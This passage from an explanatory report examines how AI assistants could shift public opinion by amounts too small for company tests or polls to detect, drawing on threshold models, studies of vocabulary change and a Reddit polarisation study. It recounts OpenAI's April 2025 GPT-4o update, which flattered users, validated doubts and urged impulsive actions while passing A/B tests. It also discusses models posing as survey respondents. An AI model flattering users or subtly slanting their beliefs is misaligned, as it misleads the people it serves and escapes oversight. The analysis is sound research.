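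In groups of 1,000 this took about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained hard to predict. One missing rioter therefore matters much less in a country than in a crowd in a square. The average threshold matters more, and a widely used assistant could change it. Mistakes do not remove tipping points altogether, because when people were less interested in acting, chance still started a cascade in some groups and not in others.

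The model assumes that everyone can see how many others have acted, but people mostly see their friends and whatever the news reports. Granovetter noted that social ties can matter more than preferences near a tipping point. Thresholds may also change during events, for example if the police arrive. Researchers would need to know a population's thresholds to predict when it will tip, and they rarely do. The model is more useful for explaining how a small shared influence could lead to a large change than for predicting where one will happen.

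### What holds a shift back

Like stubbornness, other media can limit a shift in the editing model if their content doesn't move along with the AI. In the example with λ at 0.2, the final shift falls from 0.033 to 0.014 if a quarter of what people see comes from outlets that stay at 0.5. If the same AI edits the outlets' articles too, the shift is 0.019. That case matters because newsrooms already use language models to write copy, as Tsirtsis and colleagues point out.

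In Bos and Bosi's model, δ corresponds to correction. With the other values in the example, people have to drop at least 17 percent of the error in every period to stop it from growing. Assuming a constant rate of correction may be too optimistic for a shared error, because fewer people are left to object as it spreads. Bos and Bosi also write that checking takes effort and that people do more of it when others do, so a society could lose the habit quite quickly once enough people stop.

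Chatbots are less persuasive when people distrust them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for the view that most academic economists share. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of the other party's leading politicians.

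Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with one. The warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40 percent). It also lowered the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34 to 22 percent. Participants who saw the warning stayed interested in the conversation, and they wrote and argued more.

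Most of the persuasive effect remained, so distrust would probably slow a shift without stopping it. Distrust might also divide the public. If an assistant would otherwise move everyone 1 point in the same direction, but only one party distrusted it, that party might move 0.72 points while the other moved the full point.

Distrust can also make people resist accurate information, as it did in this experiment, where the chatbot was correcting mistakes. The participants knew they were debating an AI system, but a reader of an edited post may not know that AI was involved. In the co-writing experiments described earlier, warning people about the assistant's bias did not reduce its effect.

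Contact with people who think differently may also limit these shifts, although the evidence is weak. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions using language models in place of people. On a five-point scale, an assistant instructed to be neutral changed the final ratings by an average of 0.123 points in groups of similar members, but only 0.069 in mixed groups. The mixed groups were also larger, with seven members instead of four, so diversity may not be the only reason for the difference. Language models that imitate people can also share flaws with the assistant they are talking to. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses for later studies to test.

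### Which numbers are real

Only a few of the quantities in these models come from observation.

| Quantity | Basis |
|---|---|
| How AI editing changes a post | Measurements of real edits, scored by classifiers |
| Who follows whom | Data from real social networks |
| Stubbornness | Assumption |
| Share of users who let AI edit their posts | Assumption |
| Growth of errors between people, checking, and the weight of new text in retraining | Assumptions |
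| Share of people's information that comes from AI | Assumption |
| Thresholds for taking action | Assumption |
| Effect of distrust | One experiment with open persuasion |
| Effect of other media and correction on a whole population | Assumption |

Some of the missing numbers are harder to find than they sound. For example, surveys measure how many people use AI, but Bos and Bosi's μ is the share of all the information people receive that comes from AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still learn most of what they know about politics from television and friends.

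Stubbornness (λ) is probably the most important unknown. If 95 percent of an opinion survives each edit, the final shift is about six times the effect of a single edit when λ is 0.1, but slightly less than that of a single edit when λ is 0.5. Earlier experiments with people support the general form of Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, but they did not measure λ for social media users who read AI-edited posts. λ probably differs between topics, since people may hold their views on abortion much more firmly than their views on nuclear energy. A platform could estimate it by letting AI edit posts in some randomly chosen communities and not in others, then surveying readers in both.

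## Why testing and polling miss a shared shift

A slant in an AI model that moved average opinion by a point or less could go undetected both in the company's tests before release and in later opinion polls. Company tests mostly check a model's answers and whether users like them. Polls have trouble separating such a small change from chance and from the effects of other events in the same months.

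### What OpenAI's tests measured

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

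The update then went through the company's usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | What happened with this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, and high-stakes topics such as suicide | The review included no specific test for sycophancy |
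| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But it had not turned that work into a test that new models had to pass. The company relied on the numbers when they conflicted with the experts' impressions.

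The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it gave no advance notice. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and other early signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

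An A/B test can reveal a change in users, because some people get the new model while others keep the old one. But OpenAI's test recorded whether people liked the answers, and sycophancy tends to make people like them more. The company in Critch and Russell's story about the email helper made the same mistake. In its first statement, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A small A/B test can also miss effects that arise only within groups of friends, as the test of the advice bot did in the companion story.

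OpenAI noticed the fault within days because the flattery was obvious. In its two accounts, it doesn't report what users came to believe or do in the meantime, although in the longer one it says the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its review and promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B results look good. Such tests find faults that someone has already thought of. OpenAI accepts that its evaluations will miss some problems and expects real-world use to reveal the subtler ones. That works if users notice the problem, but a slight political slant may look normal to each of them.

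### No comparison group

Researchers can measure the effect of a new medium most easily when some people get it later than others. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, used the uneven spread of Fox News, a conservative American television channel that launched in October 1996. Cable companies had limited room for channels and added Fox News at different times. By November 2000, about a fifth of the towns in the study had it, while many neighbouring towns did not.

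The two economists compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns. They estimate that Fox News raised that share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. They also checked earlier elections and found that the towns that later got the channel had not already been moving towards the Republicans faster than the rest.

Suppose that national events move every town by c points and that Fox News adds e points where it is available. Towns with the channel move by c + e and towns without it move by c, so the method finds e by subtracting one from the other. If every town had received Fox News on the same day, they would all have moved by c + e, and no one could have told from the election results how much of that came from the channel.

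Facebook also spread unevenly at first. It started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to one college after another until September 2006, when it admitted the general public. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. Their index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived, which they equate to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25 percent.

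That estimate applies to an early version of Facebook. As *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, it had no feed of content and no general photo sharing. Later features were added after anyone could join, so the dates when colleges gained access can't be used to measure their effects.

AI companies leave researchers even less time. The GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users within two days. Many people still don't use AI, but they differ from users in age, country and much else. In the large survey from late 2025 described earlier, about nine in ten internet users aged 16 to 24 had used some form of AI in the past month. The remaining tenth are probably unusual in other ways, so any difference between their opinions and their peers' may have nothing to do with AI.

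### Effects that reach non-users

Comparing users with non-users can also fail because the effect spreads. Suppose that an assistant moves its users by d points and that non-users, who read what users write and talk to them, move by a fraction s of that. The comparison shows

Difference between users and non-users = d − sd = (1 − s)d

If p is the share of people who use the assistant, the average opinion moves by

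Shift in the whole population = [p + (1 − p)s]d

The table assumes that half the population uses the assistant and that users move 2 points.

| Spillover s | Difference that a comparison shows | Actual shift in the population |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 points | 0.5 points |
| 0 | 2 points | 1 point |
| 0.5 | 1 point | 1.5 points |
| 1 | 0 points | 2 points |

The more the effect spreads to non-users, the smaller it looks in the comparison. When s is 1, the shift is the largest in the table, but the comparison finds no effect. This happens in the model of AI-edited posts described earlier, where people who never use the editing tool move as far as those who do. When s is negative, non-users react against what they hear, and the comparison exaggerates the shift. Nobody has measured s for AI assistants.

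Random assignment does not remove this problem. If an experimenter picks people scattered across a large country, the participants rarely meet, so the comparison estimates d well but leaves out whatever they pass on to others. If the experimenter instead gives the assistant to half the members of one social network, the other half hear from them, so their opinions no longer show what would have happened without the assistant.

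Braghieri and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier experiments that paid individuals to use less social media for between one and 12 weeks. People adjust their use to that of their peers, and a peer's use may affect them even if they stay off social media. Someone who quits alone is therefore in a different position from a student at a college without Facebook. Comparing whole colleges captures the effects that students have on each other, but it misses influence that travels between colleges. It also removes anything that affected students everywhere in the same way. This helps researchers exclude the effects of a recession, but it hides any common influence they are trying to find.

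### How many people a survey needs

Even with a perfect comparison group, a small shift is hard to tell from chance. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80 percent, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For a yes-or-no question, if the share answering yes is p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, they need roughly

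People in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the desired power. For a shift from 50 to 51 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4999/0.0001, or about 39,000 people in each group. Halving the shift quadruples the required number.

| Shift from an even split | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
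| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

An ordinary national poll samples about 1,000 people. If opinion shifted by 1 point between two such polls, the chance of a statistically significant difference would be about 7 percent, hardly more than the 5 percent expected from chance alone. The shift would need to be about 6.3 points for the two polls to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The survey from late 2025 covered more than 240,000 people in 54 economies, but only about 4,400 in each, enough to detect a change of about 3 points in one country.

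A pollster could combine 39 weekly polls from before the shift with 39 from after it, but that would take a year and a half, long enough for other things to change people's minds. Larger samples also don't fix some errors. If people who rely heavily on AI become less willing to answer surveys, their missing answers will distort a sample of 39,000 as much as one of 1,000.

A shift of a given number of percentage points takes fewer people to detect when the behaviour is rare, but still more than most polls include. To detect a rise in vaccine refusal from 2 to 2.5 percent, researchers would need about 13,800 parents in each group. Scales that record degrees of agreement also help. Even so, hidden persuasion in Kalla's eight-week experiment had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which would take about 13,600 people per group to detect reliably. The experiment had 3,160 across all three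 groups. Surveying the same people before and after would reduce the number needed to about 4,900 per group if their earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8.

### Everything else that moves opinion

Wars, prices and elections also move opinion while people are using AI, often by much more than AI does. In the towns DellaVigna and Kaplan studied, the Republican share of the vote rose by 3.47 points between 1996 and 2000, five to nine times their estimate of the Fox News effect. The change also varied widely between towns, with a standard deviation of 4.02 points.

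In a simple comparison, towns with Fox News moved 0.25 points less towards the Republicans than towns without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate became positive after the economists adjusted for the make-up of each town's population, and statistically significant only after they also adjusted for the size of its cable system. Their preferred figures come from comparing towns in the same congressional district or county.

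An earlier draft of the study found no effect. It gave small towns as much weight as large ones, and it included 289 towns where only some neighbourhoods had the channel and 257 with doubtful voting data. The later changes to these choices seem reasonable, but a result that depends on them deserves some caution. Whether or not the later finding is right, a null result in a first analysis is weak evidence that a medium has no influence.

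Spiro met a similar problem when he looked for signs of AI influence on the forecasting site Metaculus. For 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, he compared the community's forecast from before that month with its forecast from February 2023 or later. The forecasts had moved towards those he obtained from language models, with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasters learn from events, and both their later forecasts and the models' forecasts tended to be closer to what eventually happened. Once he accounted for the outcomes, the remaining movement towards the models' forecasts was small and could easily have been due to chance.

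That result does not rule out an influence. Spiro calculated that the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. He suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but his standard error implies about 1,300 for 80 percent power. An influence would also be harder to detect in these forecasts because Metaculus users are unusually skilled and the site publishes a median, which may hardly move if a minority copies a chatbot. People had also had little time to adopt ChatGPT by February 2023.

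Slow drift is also hard to detect because it changes what counts as normal. An assistant that moved opinion by 0.1 points a month would shift it by 6 points in five years, but each monthly poll would look too much like the last to reveal the change. By the time the total became obvious, prices, governments and the population would have changed as well, making the cause hard to identify.

A large trend can be visible for years before people agree on its cause. Braghieri and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018, and write that the ultimate causes are still largely unknown. Under fairly strong assumptions, they calculate that Facebook's arrival accounts for about 24 percent of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. They could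 calculate this only because Facebook's rollout, which had ended years earlier, was uneven.

### Opinions people hide

A poll can also be wrong because people don't say what they think. *Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989), uses this to explain why some revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran's rule ended, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917, Lenin said in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before a revolution came to Russia, where one began within weeks.

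In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference x, from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's, and chooses which side to support in public. Supporting a side brings greater rewards when more people already support it, but supporting the side they privately reject compromises their integrity. Each person has almost no influence on who wins, so people weigh only these personal gains and losses.

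In a simple version, the reward equals the share of people on a side and the cost equals the distance between a person's private and public positions. If people expect a share S of the public to support the opposition, someone joins it when

x > 1 − S

Suppose that 20 percent of the population has an x of 0.9 and openly opposes the government. The other 80 percent have an x of 0.78. They would also prefer the government to go, but they are below the threshold of 0.8, so they keep supporting it in public. A poll of what people are willing to say would show 80 percent support for the government. If an assistant then raises everyone's x by 0.03, the 80 percent reach 0.81 and all change sides, though the poll would have shown no movement until then.

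In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the argument to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. People had hidden their dislike of their governments, which misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. Polling existed there, but every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion reminded researchers that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances", so citizens could not learn from it how many others shared their views.

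Kuran also explains why a revolution looks inevitable afterwards. Once people speak freely, they reveal so many grievances that writers can find support for almost any theory. If AI caused a shift in opinion, writers could likewise find many other explanations for it.

The theory is a limited guide to AI and public opinion. Kuran picked revolutions that had surprised the world, so his cases can't show how often hidden opinions lead to sudden change. They also come from countries where dissent was dangerous. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) notes that such accounts of 1989 stress how little people in an authoritarian state know about each other's views. Anonymous surveys and frequent elections make that ignorance less likely in a democracy, and Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. Hidden opinion is a bigger obstacle on subjects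 that people find embarrassing and never vote on.

### When the observers use the same systems

Journalists, analysts and survey writers may use the same assistants as everyone else. If a model presents a contested claim as common sense, a reporter who drafts with it may see nothing worth reporting. Pollsters who ask it to write questions may get the same slanted wording in every poll. These effects are hypothetical, and direct evidence about journalists and pollsters is lacking.

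Researchers who study AI already rely on it. The Princeton team that tested ChatGPT's memory had two AI models rate the answers for political slant, and Spiro used language models to sort his forecasting questions by topic. He checked the sorting by comparing two separate runs. They agreed closely, which shows that the models were consistent, but both runs could have made the same mistake.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports experiments that used records of keystrokes, mouse activity, timing and browser tab switches to detect survey respondents who let a language model answer for them. It recommends that researchers give explicit instructions about AI, ask respondents whether they used it, track keystrokes and include open-ended attention checks.

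*Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) warns that older safeguards, such as attention and consistency checks, may fail because language models express plausible preferences well in an assigned role. Someone could use these models to bias an election poll. The paper suggests adding hard reasoning tasks, because models told to play different people stopped behaving differently on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) treats AI answers as a form of pollution, and *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) argues that inexpensive agents, AI programs that can carry out tasks on their own, have made this pollution harder to limit.

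AI-written survey answers can hide a real shift in opinion or create a false one. Suppose people are evenly split on a question, but a popular model answers yes 70 percent of the time. If the share of responses written by the model rises from zero to 5 percent, the poll moves from 50 to 51 percent yes, although no person has changed their mind. If that share and the model's answers then stay constant, the poll will show only 95 percent of any real change. A false shift is the more serious problem, since it could be as large as the effect researchers are trying to find. Online surveys that pay strangers to take part are probably more exposed than telephone interviews.

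### Whether an undetectable effect matters

The size of shift that goes undetected depends on the survey, and two ordinary polls would miss a 6-point shift about one time in four. Even with better surveys, a sceptic may argue that an effect too small to detect is too small to worry about. That argument is strong when the effect is small, steady and spread evenly. A half-point shift makes no practical difference to a policy that 70 percent of people support, and guarding against every influence of that size would not be worth the effort. If the effect keeps growing, it will eventually become visible, though possibly too late for anyone to identify its cause.

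The reply is much weaker for close votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News moved 10,757 votes to George W. Bush in Florida in 2000, assuming that the channel had the same effect there as in the towns they studied. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by an official margin of 537 votes. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, so 269 switches, or 0.0045 percent of the votes cast, would have reversed the result. A survey would need about 1.9 billion people in each group to detect a shift of that size.

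In a contest that close, bad weather or a confusing ballot paper could also have changed the result, so an AI assistant would be one of many small causes that might decide it. Unlike most of them, it would push in the same direction in every close race. But most races are not close, and nobody can predict long beforehand which ones will be.

Thresholds pose a similar problem for the sceptic. In the earlier example of people who wait for others to act, lowering the average threshold from 25 to 24 percent raised participation from 4 percent to nearly everyone. A survey of about 2,300 people before and after could detect that small change if people knew their own thresholds and reported them honestly, but few people could say exactly how many others would have to act before they did. Pollsters could more easily count the people already taking part, but that number would stay low until shortly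 before it jumped. The sceptic would still be right about populations far from a tipping point.

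## Measuring a shift that is under way: methods and findings

Researchers have looked for AI's influence on the public by studying people's vocabulary, elections, and forecasts and online comments from before and after ChatGPT's launch. They have found clear changes in how people write and speak, but little reliable evidence of changes in what people think.

### Words that AI models favour

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "crucial", so a sudden rise in those words can show how far AI-written text has spread. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined 15.1 million abstracts, the short summaries at the start of research papers, from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it each year. They then extended the trend from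 2021 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected it, by two more years:

Expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word became less common between 2021 and 2022, the formula uses its 2022 frequency as the prediction for 2024. For a word that appeared in 1 percent of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2 percent in 2022, the formula predicts 1.6 percent for 2024. If 4 percent of abstracts actually contained the word that year, the excess is 2.4 percentage points.

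The word "potential" had an excess of 5.2 percentage points, and "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The words that surged in 2024 were almost all stylistic, which no new disease or discovery would explain. Those that surged in researchers' writing during the Covid pandemic were almost all about the subject being studied, such as "respiratory".

The researchers then counted abstracts that contained at least one of ten common style words, including "crucial" and "notably". The share was 13.4 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate list of 291 rarer words, the gap was 13.6 points. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts published in 2024. The true share could be higher because AI can edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words.

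The figure could also be too high. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish text edited with AI from text by people who have picked up words typical of AI, though they expect the second effect to be much smaller. Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. The excess was about 20 points in China and South Korea but only about 5 in the United Kingdom and Australia, perhaps because native English speakers use AI just as often but remove the words that sound odd.

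*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) applied the approach to the full text of papers and estimated that 89 percent showed signs of AI assistance by the end of 2025. This figure is higher than 13.5 percent partly because a full paper has many more places for a telltale word to appear than an abstract does. One paper cited in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) objects that vocabulary changes are not a calibrated measure of how common AI writing is.

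The same kind of change has appeared outside science and outside English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1 continue news articles and compared its text with what the journalists had written. The model overused verbs meaning "emphasise" in 24 of the 34 languages. In the ten languages with longer records, the words it overused became more common in the news after 2022, though the increases were smaller than in scientific English.

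### From writing to speech

Speech is a better test than writing of whether people have adopted AI's words, because a writer who accepts AI's edits may never use those words anywhere else. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. A later version of their study covers 824,634 episodes published between 2017 and April 2026, all conversations that a classifier judged to be unscripted.

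The researchers estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by blending the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT does not favour. They weighted these so that the blend matched the frequency of the word being studied as closely as possible before ChatGPT's launch. Economists call such a blend a synthetic control. The researchers left out close synonyms because ChatGPT might have changed how often people used those too.

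In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to 44 percent above the synthetic control (95 percent confidence interval 22 to 63 percent), but later fell below the control.

| Podcasts | "Delve" 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's launch | "Delve" in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
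| General sample | +9% | −35% |

The early rises in education and in the general sample could be due to chance, and there was a slight fall in sports podcasts. But "delve" was one of many words that rose. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their synthetic controls and eight less common. The researchers found no such increase when they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had launched in various earlier months.

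Some hosts may have prepared with ChatGPT and repeated words from their notes, even in an unscripted conversation. To test whether people adopt a chatbot's words directly, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

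These studies are the clearest evidence so far of a correlated effect on behaviour, but not of a change in belief, because a person can say "delve" more often without changing their opinion about taxes.

The conditions were also unusually good for measurement. For about 18 months most users talked to a single model with a peculiar vocabulary, and the researchers knew which words to look for. A sudden rise in podcast guests saying "delve" has few plausible causes other than ChatGPT, whereas support for gun control can rise for many reasons. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI, while OpenAI's newer models also used it less. People would not avoid a political slant in this way if nobody had noticed it.

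### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

Spiro looked for AI's influence on people's judgements by comparing the Metaculus community's forecasts from before and after ChatGPT's launch on the 179 questions described earlier. To separate any pull towards the models' forecasts from movement towards the truth, he estimated the two together:

Change in forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

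Here b measures movement towards the truth and c measures any additional pull towards the models. The estimate for b was 0.061, clearly above zero. The estimate for c was 0.023, which means that when the models' forecast was 10 points above the community's, the community moved up by about an additional 0.23 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for this additional movement is −0.27 to 0.73 points, which includes both no influence and a pull three times as strong as the estimate. The study had only 23 percent power to detect an effect of the estimated size. The forecasts also showed no sign of narrowing.

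Another difficulty is that Spiro obtained the models' forecasts in 2025, from GPT-4o and others of its generation, whereas people who consulted a chatbot in early 2023 were using older models. If the older models gave different answers, he was measuring movement towards the wrong target.

In a separate test, Spiro asked whether people had begun to make mistakes on the same subjects as the models. He sorted questions into five categories, such as health and technology, and calculated how far forecasts in each were too high or too low on average. Before ChatGPT's release, the correlation between the community's errors and the models' was 0.87. Afterwards it fell to −0.28, whereas AI influence would have raised it.

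Five categories are far too few to establish this. The change was not statistically significant, and there were only six questions on health and eight on technology after the launch. Without the technology category, the correlations are about 0.55 before the launch and 0.41 after it, so the apparent reversal depends on those eight questions. Some of the original resemblance may reflect shared outcomes, as with the correlation between the models' own errors.

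Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from people. If he is right, a before-and-after comparison could miss an important kind of influence. An assistant that repeats a common mistake may keep people from correcting it, in which case their opinions would not change.

### Political comments on Reddit

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT made political discussion more polarised. The researchers collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its vocabulary with that of each party's members of Congress in 2021.

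Wang and colleagues compared the three months before ChatGPT's launch with the three months after it, using the same months a year earlier as a control. Relative to that control, liberals became more liberal by 0.0030 points and conservatives more conservative by 0.0026. The researchers calculate that these shifts, though numerically small, would move a typical liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side.

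However, their own results show that neither group moved much in the year ChatGPT came out. The difference comes almost entirely from the control year, when both groups moved towards the centre.

| Authors | Change in the control year | Change in the ChatGPT year | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservatives | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Less active liberals | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
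| Less active conservatives | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

This pattern could come from the way the researchers sorted people. They classified commenters as liberal or conservative by their average score from June through November 2021, which includes all three "before" months of the control year. Suppose someone with no political lean wrote five comments in that period and happened to use a few liberal-sounding phrases. The researchers would count that person as a liberal. Their later comments would probably score closer to zero, so they would seem to have moved to the right. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

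In the control year, the sorting period ended just as the "after" months began, so the movement towards the centre would have appeared at that point. Both halves of the ChatGPT year came long after the sorting period, so they would show little or no such movement. Subtracting one year from the other would then make polarisation appear to begin in the week of the launch. Because an average of a few comments depends more on chance, the effect would also be strongest among less active authors, which is what the study found.

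Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger effect among less active authors to greater use of ChatGPT, because their comments also became longer and more like AI text relative to the control year. They report that moving the assumed launch date by three weeks, six months or a year did not produce the same polarisation. Sorting authors by comments from well before both years would be a more direct check. Without that check, the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT polarised the forum.

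The study also found that comments became slightly less hostile in the ChatGPT year itself. But the months before the launch included the campaign for the November 2022 midterm elections, so people may have calmed down because the vote was over.

### Places and people with different access

Comparisons over time are more convincing when some people get a technology later than others, as with Fox News and Facebook. AI has also spread unevenly in a few respects; France, for example, still had no Google AI Overviews in 2025. Researchers could compare how opinion changed in France and in a neighbouring country that had the summaries, on a subject where the summaries lean one way.

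The comparison would be valid only if opinion in the two countries would otherwise have moved by the same amount. An election or a scandal in France could easily make that assumption false. French speakers just across the border might be a better comparison than the rest of a neighbouring country, since they follow some of the same news. Even then, people in France can use ChatGPT, so the comparison would measure only what AI Overviews add.

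Access to AI answers has also differed by subject. Google began giving them about Covid later than about other illnesses, so researchers could compare how beliefs about Covid and other illnesses changed. In the United States, though, the change in government policy on Covid misinformation may also have affected beliefs.

Italy offers a shorter natural experiment, because ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks in April 2023 after the national data protection authority intervened. In principle, researchers could compare Italians with people in countries that kept access. If 5 percent of Italian adults had been using ChatGPT and losing it moved their opinions by 1 point, the national average would move by 0.05 points. A survey would need nearly 16 million people in each group to detect that change. Surveying only people who had used ChatGPT before the suspension would reduce the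 number to about 39,000 per group, but some of them may have bypassed the block, which would make any effect harder to detect.

Researchers can also compare people who start using AI at different times. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed 2,041 American households that adopted chatbots between December 2022 and December 2023, comparing those that had adopted with those that had not yet done so. About 20 weeks after adoption, traditional web searches had fallen by more than 20 percent. Smaller websites lost visitors, while the most popular ones did not.

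These results measure where people look for information rather than what they believe, but the same method would work with repeated opinion surveys. The method's main weakness is that people choose when to adopt. Someone who starts university may take up ChatGPT and change their political views in the same month, without one causing the other. Padilla and colleagues found that visits to email, shopping and news sites did not change after adoption, so a general change in online activity is unlikely to explain their results. But a change in someone's life could still affect their opinions without affecting how often they check their email. The method also becomes harder to use as the number of people who have not yet adopted falls.

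### Surveys linked to conversations

The browsing data that Padilla and colleagues used show when someone visited ChatGPT but not what they asked or what it answered. Researchers could fill this gap with a linked panel, surveying the same people every few months and, with their consent, collecting their conversations with AI assistants in between. They could then check whether people who received slanted answers on a subject changed their views more than people who did not ask about it.

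Such a comparison could easily confuse cause and effect, because someone who asks a chatbot about immigration may already be reconsidering their position. It would be better to compare people who asked similar questions but received different answers. Some of these differences have nothing to do with the person asking, since chatbots vary their wording by chance and a model update can change the usual answer from one week to the next. But if every assistant gives nearly the same slanted answer, there will be little variation to study.

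The number of useful participants also shrinks quickly. Padilla and colleagues began with records from about 1.18 million people. Only 74,940 were active often enough to include, and 2,041 of those met the definition of a chatbot adopter. If 5 percent of a panel of 2,041 people asked a chatbot about a particular policy, that group would have about 100 people. Even if people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, the smallest difference researchers could reliably detect between that group and the rest would be about 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of hidden persuasion in Kalla's eight-week experiment.

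Privacy concerns make recruitment harder. People tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and other people who have not agreed to take part. Those willing to share such conversations probably differ from most users, and they may delete the most revealing ones or stop asking certain questions once they know researchers will read them. Software on the participant's device could label each conversation by subject and slant, and send researchers only the labels. That would protect privacy better, but researchers would have fewer ways to check the labels.

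### The elections of 2024

Elections measure real choices instead of survey answers. In 2023 and 2024, countries with nearly half the world's population held elections. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the predicted wave of AI manipulation did not occur, and concludes that AI mattered much less than familiar influences, such as politicians who were willing to lie.

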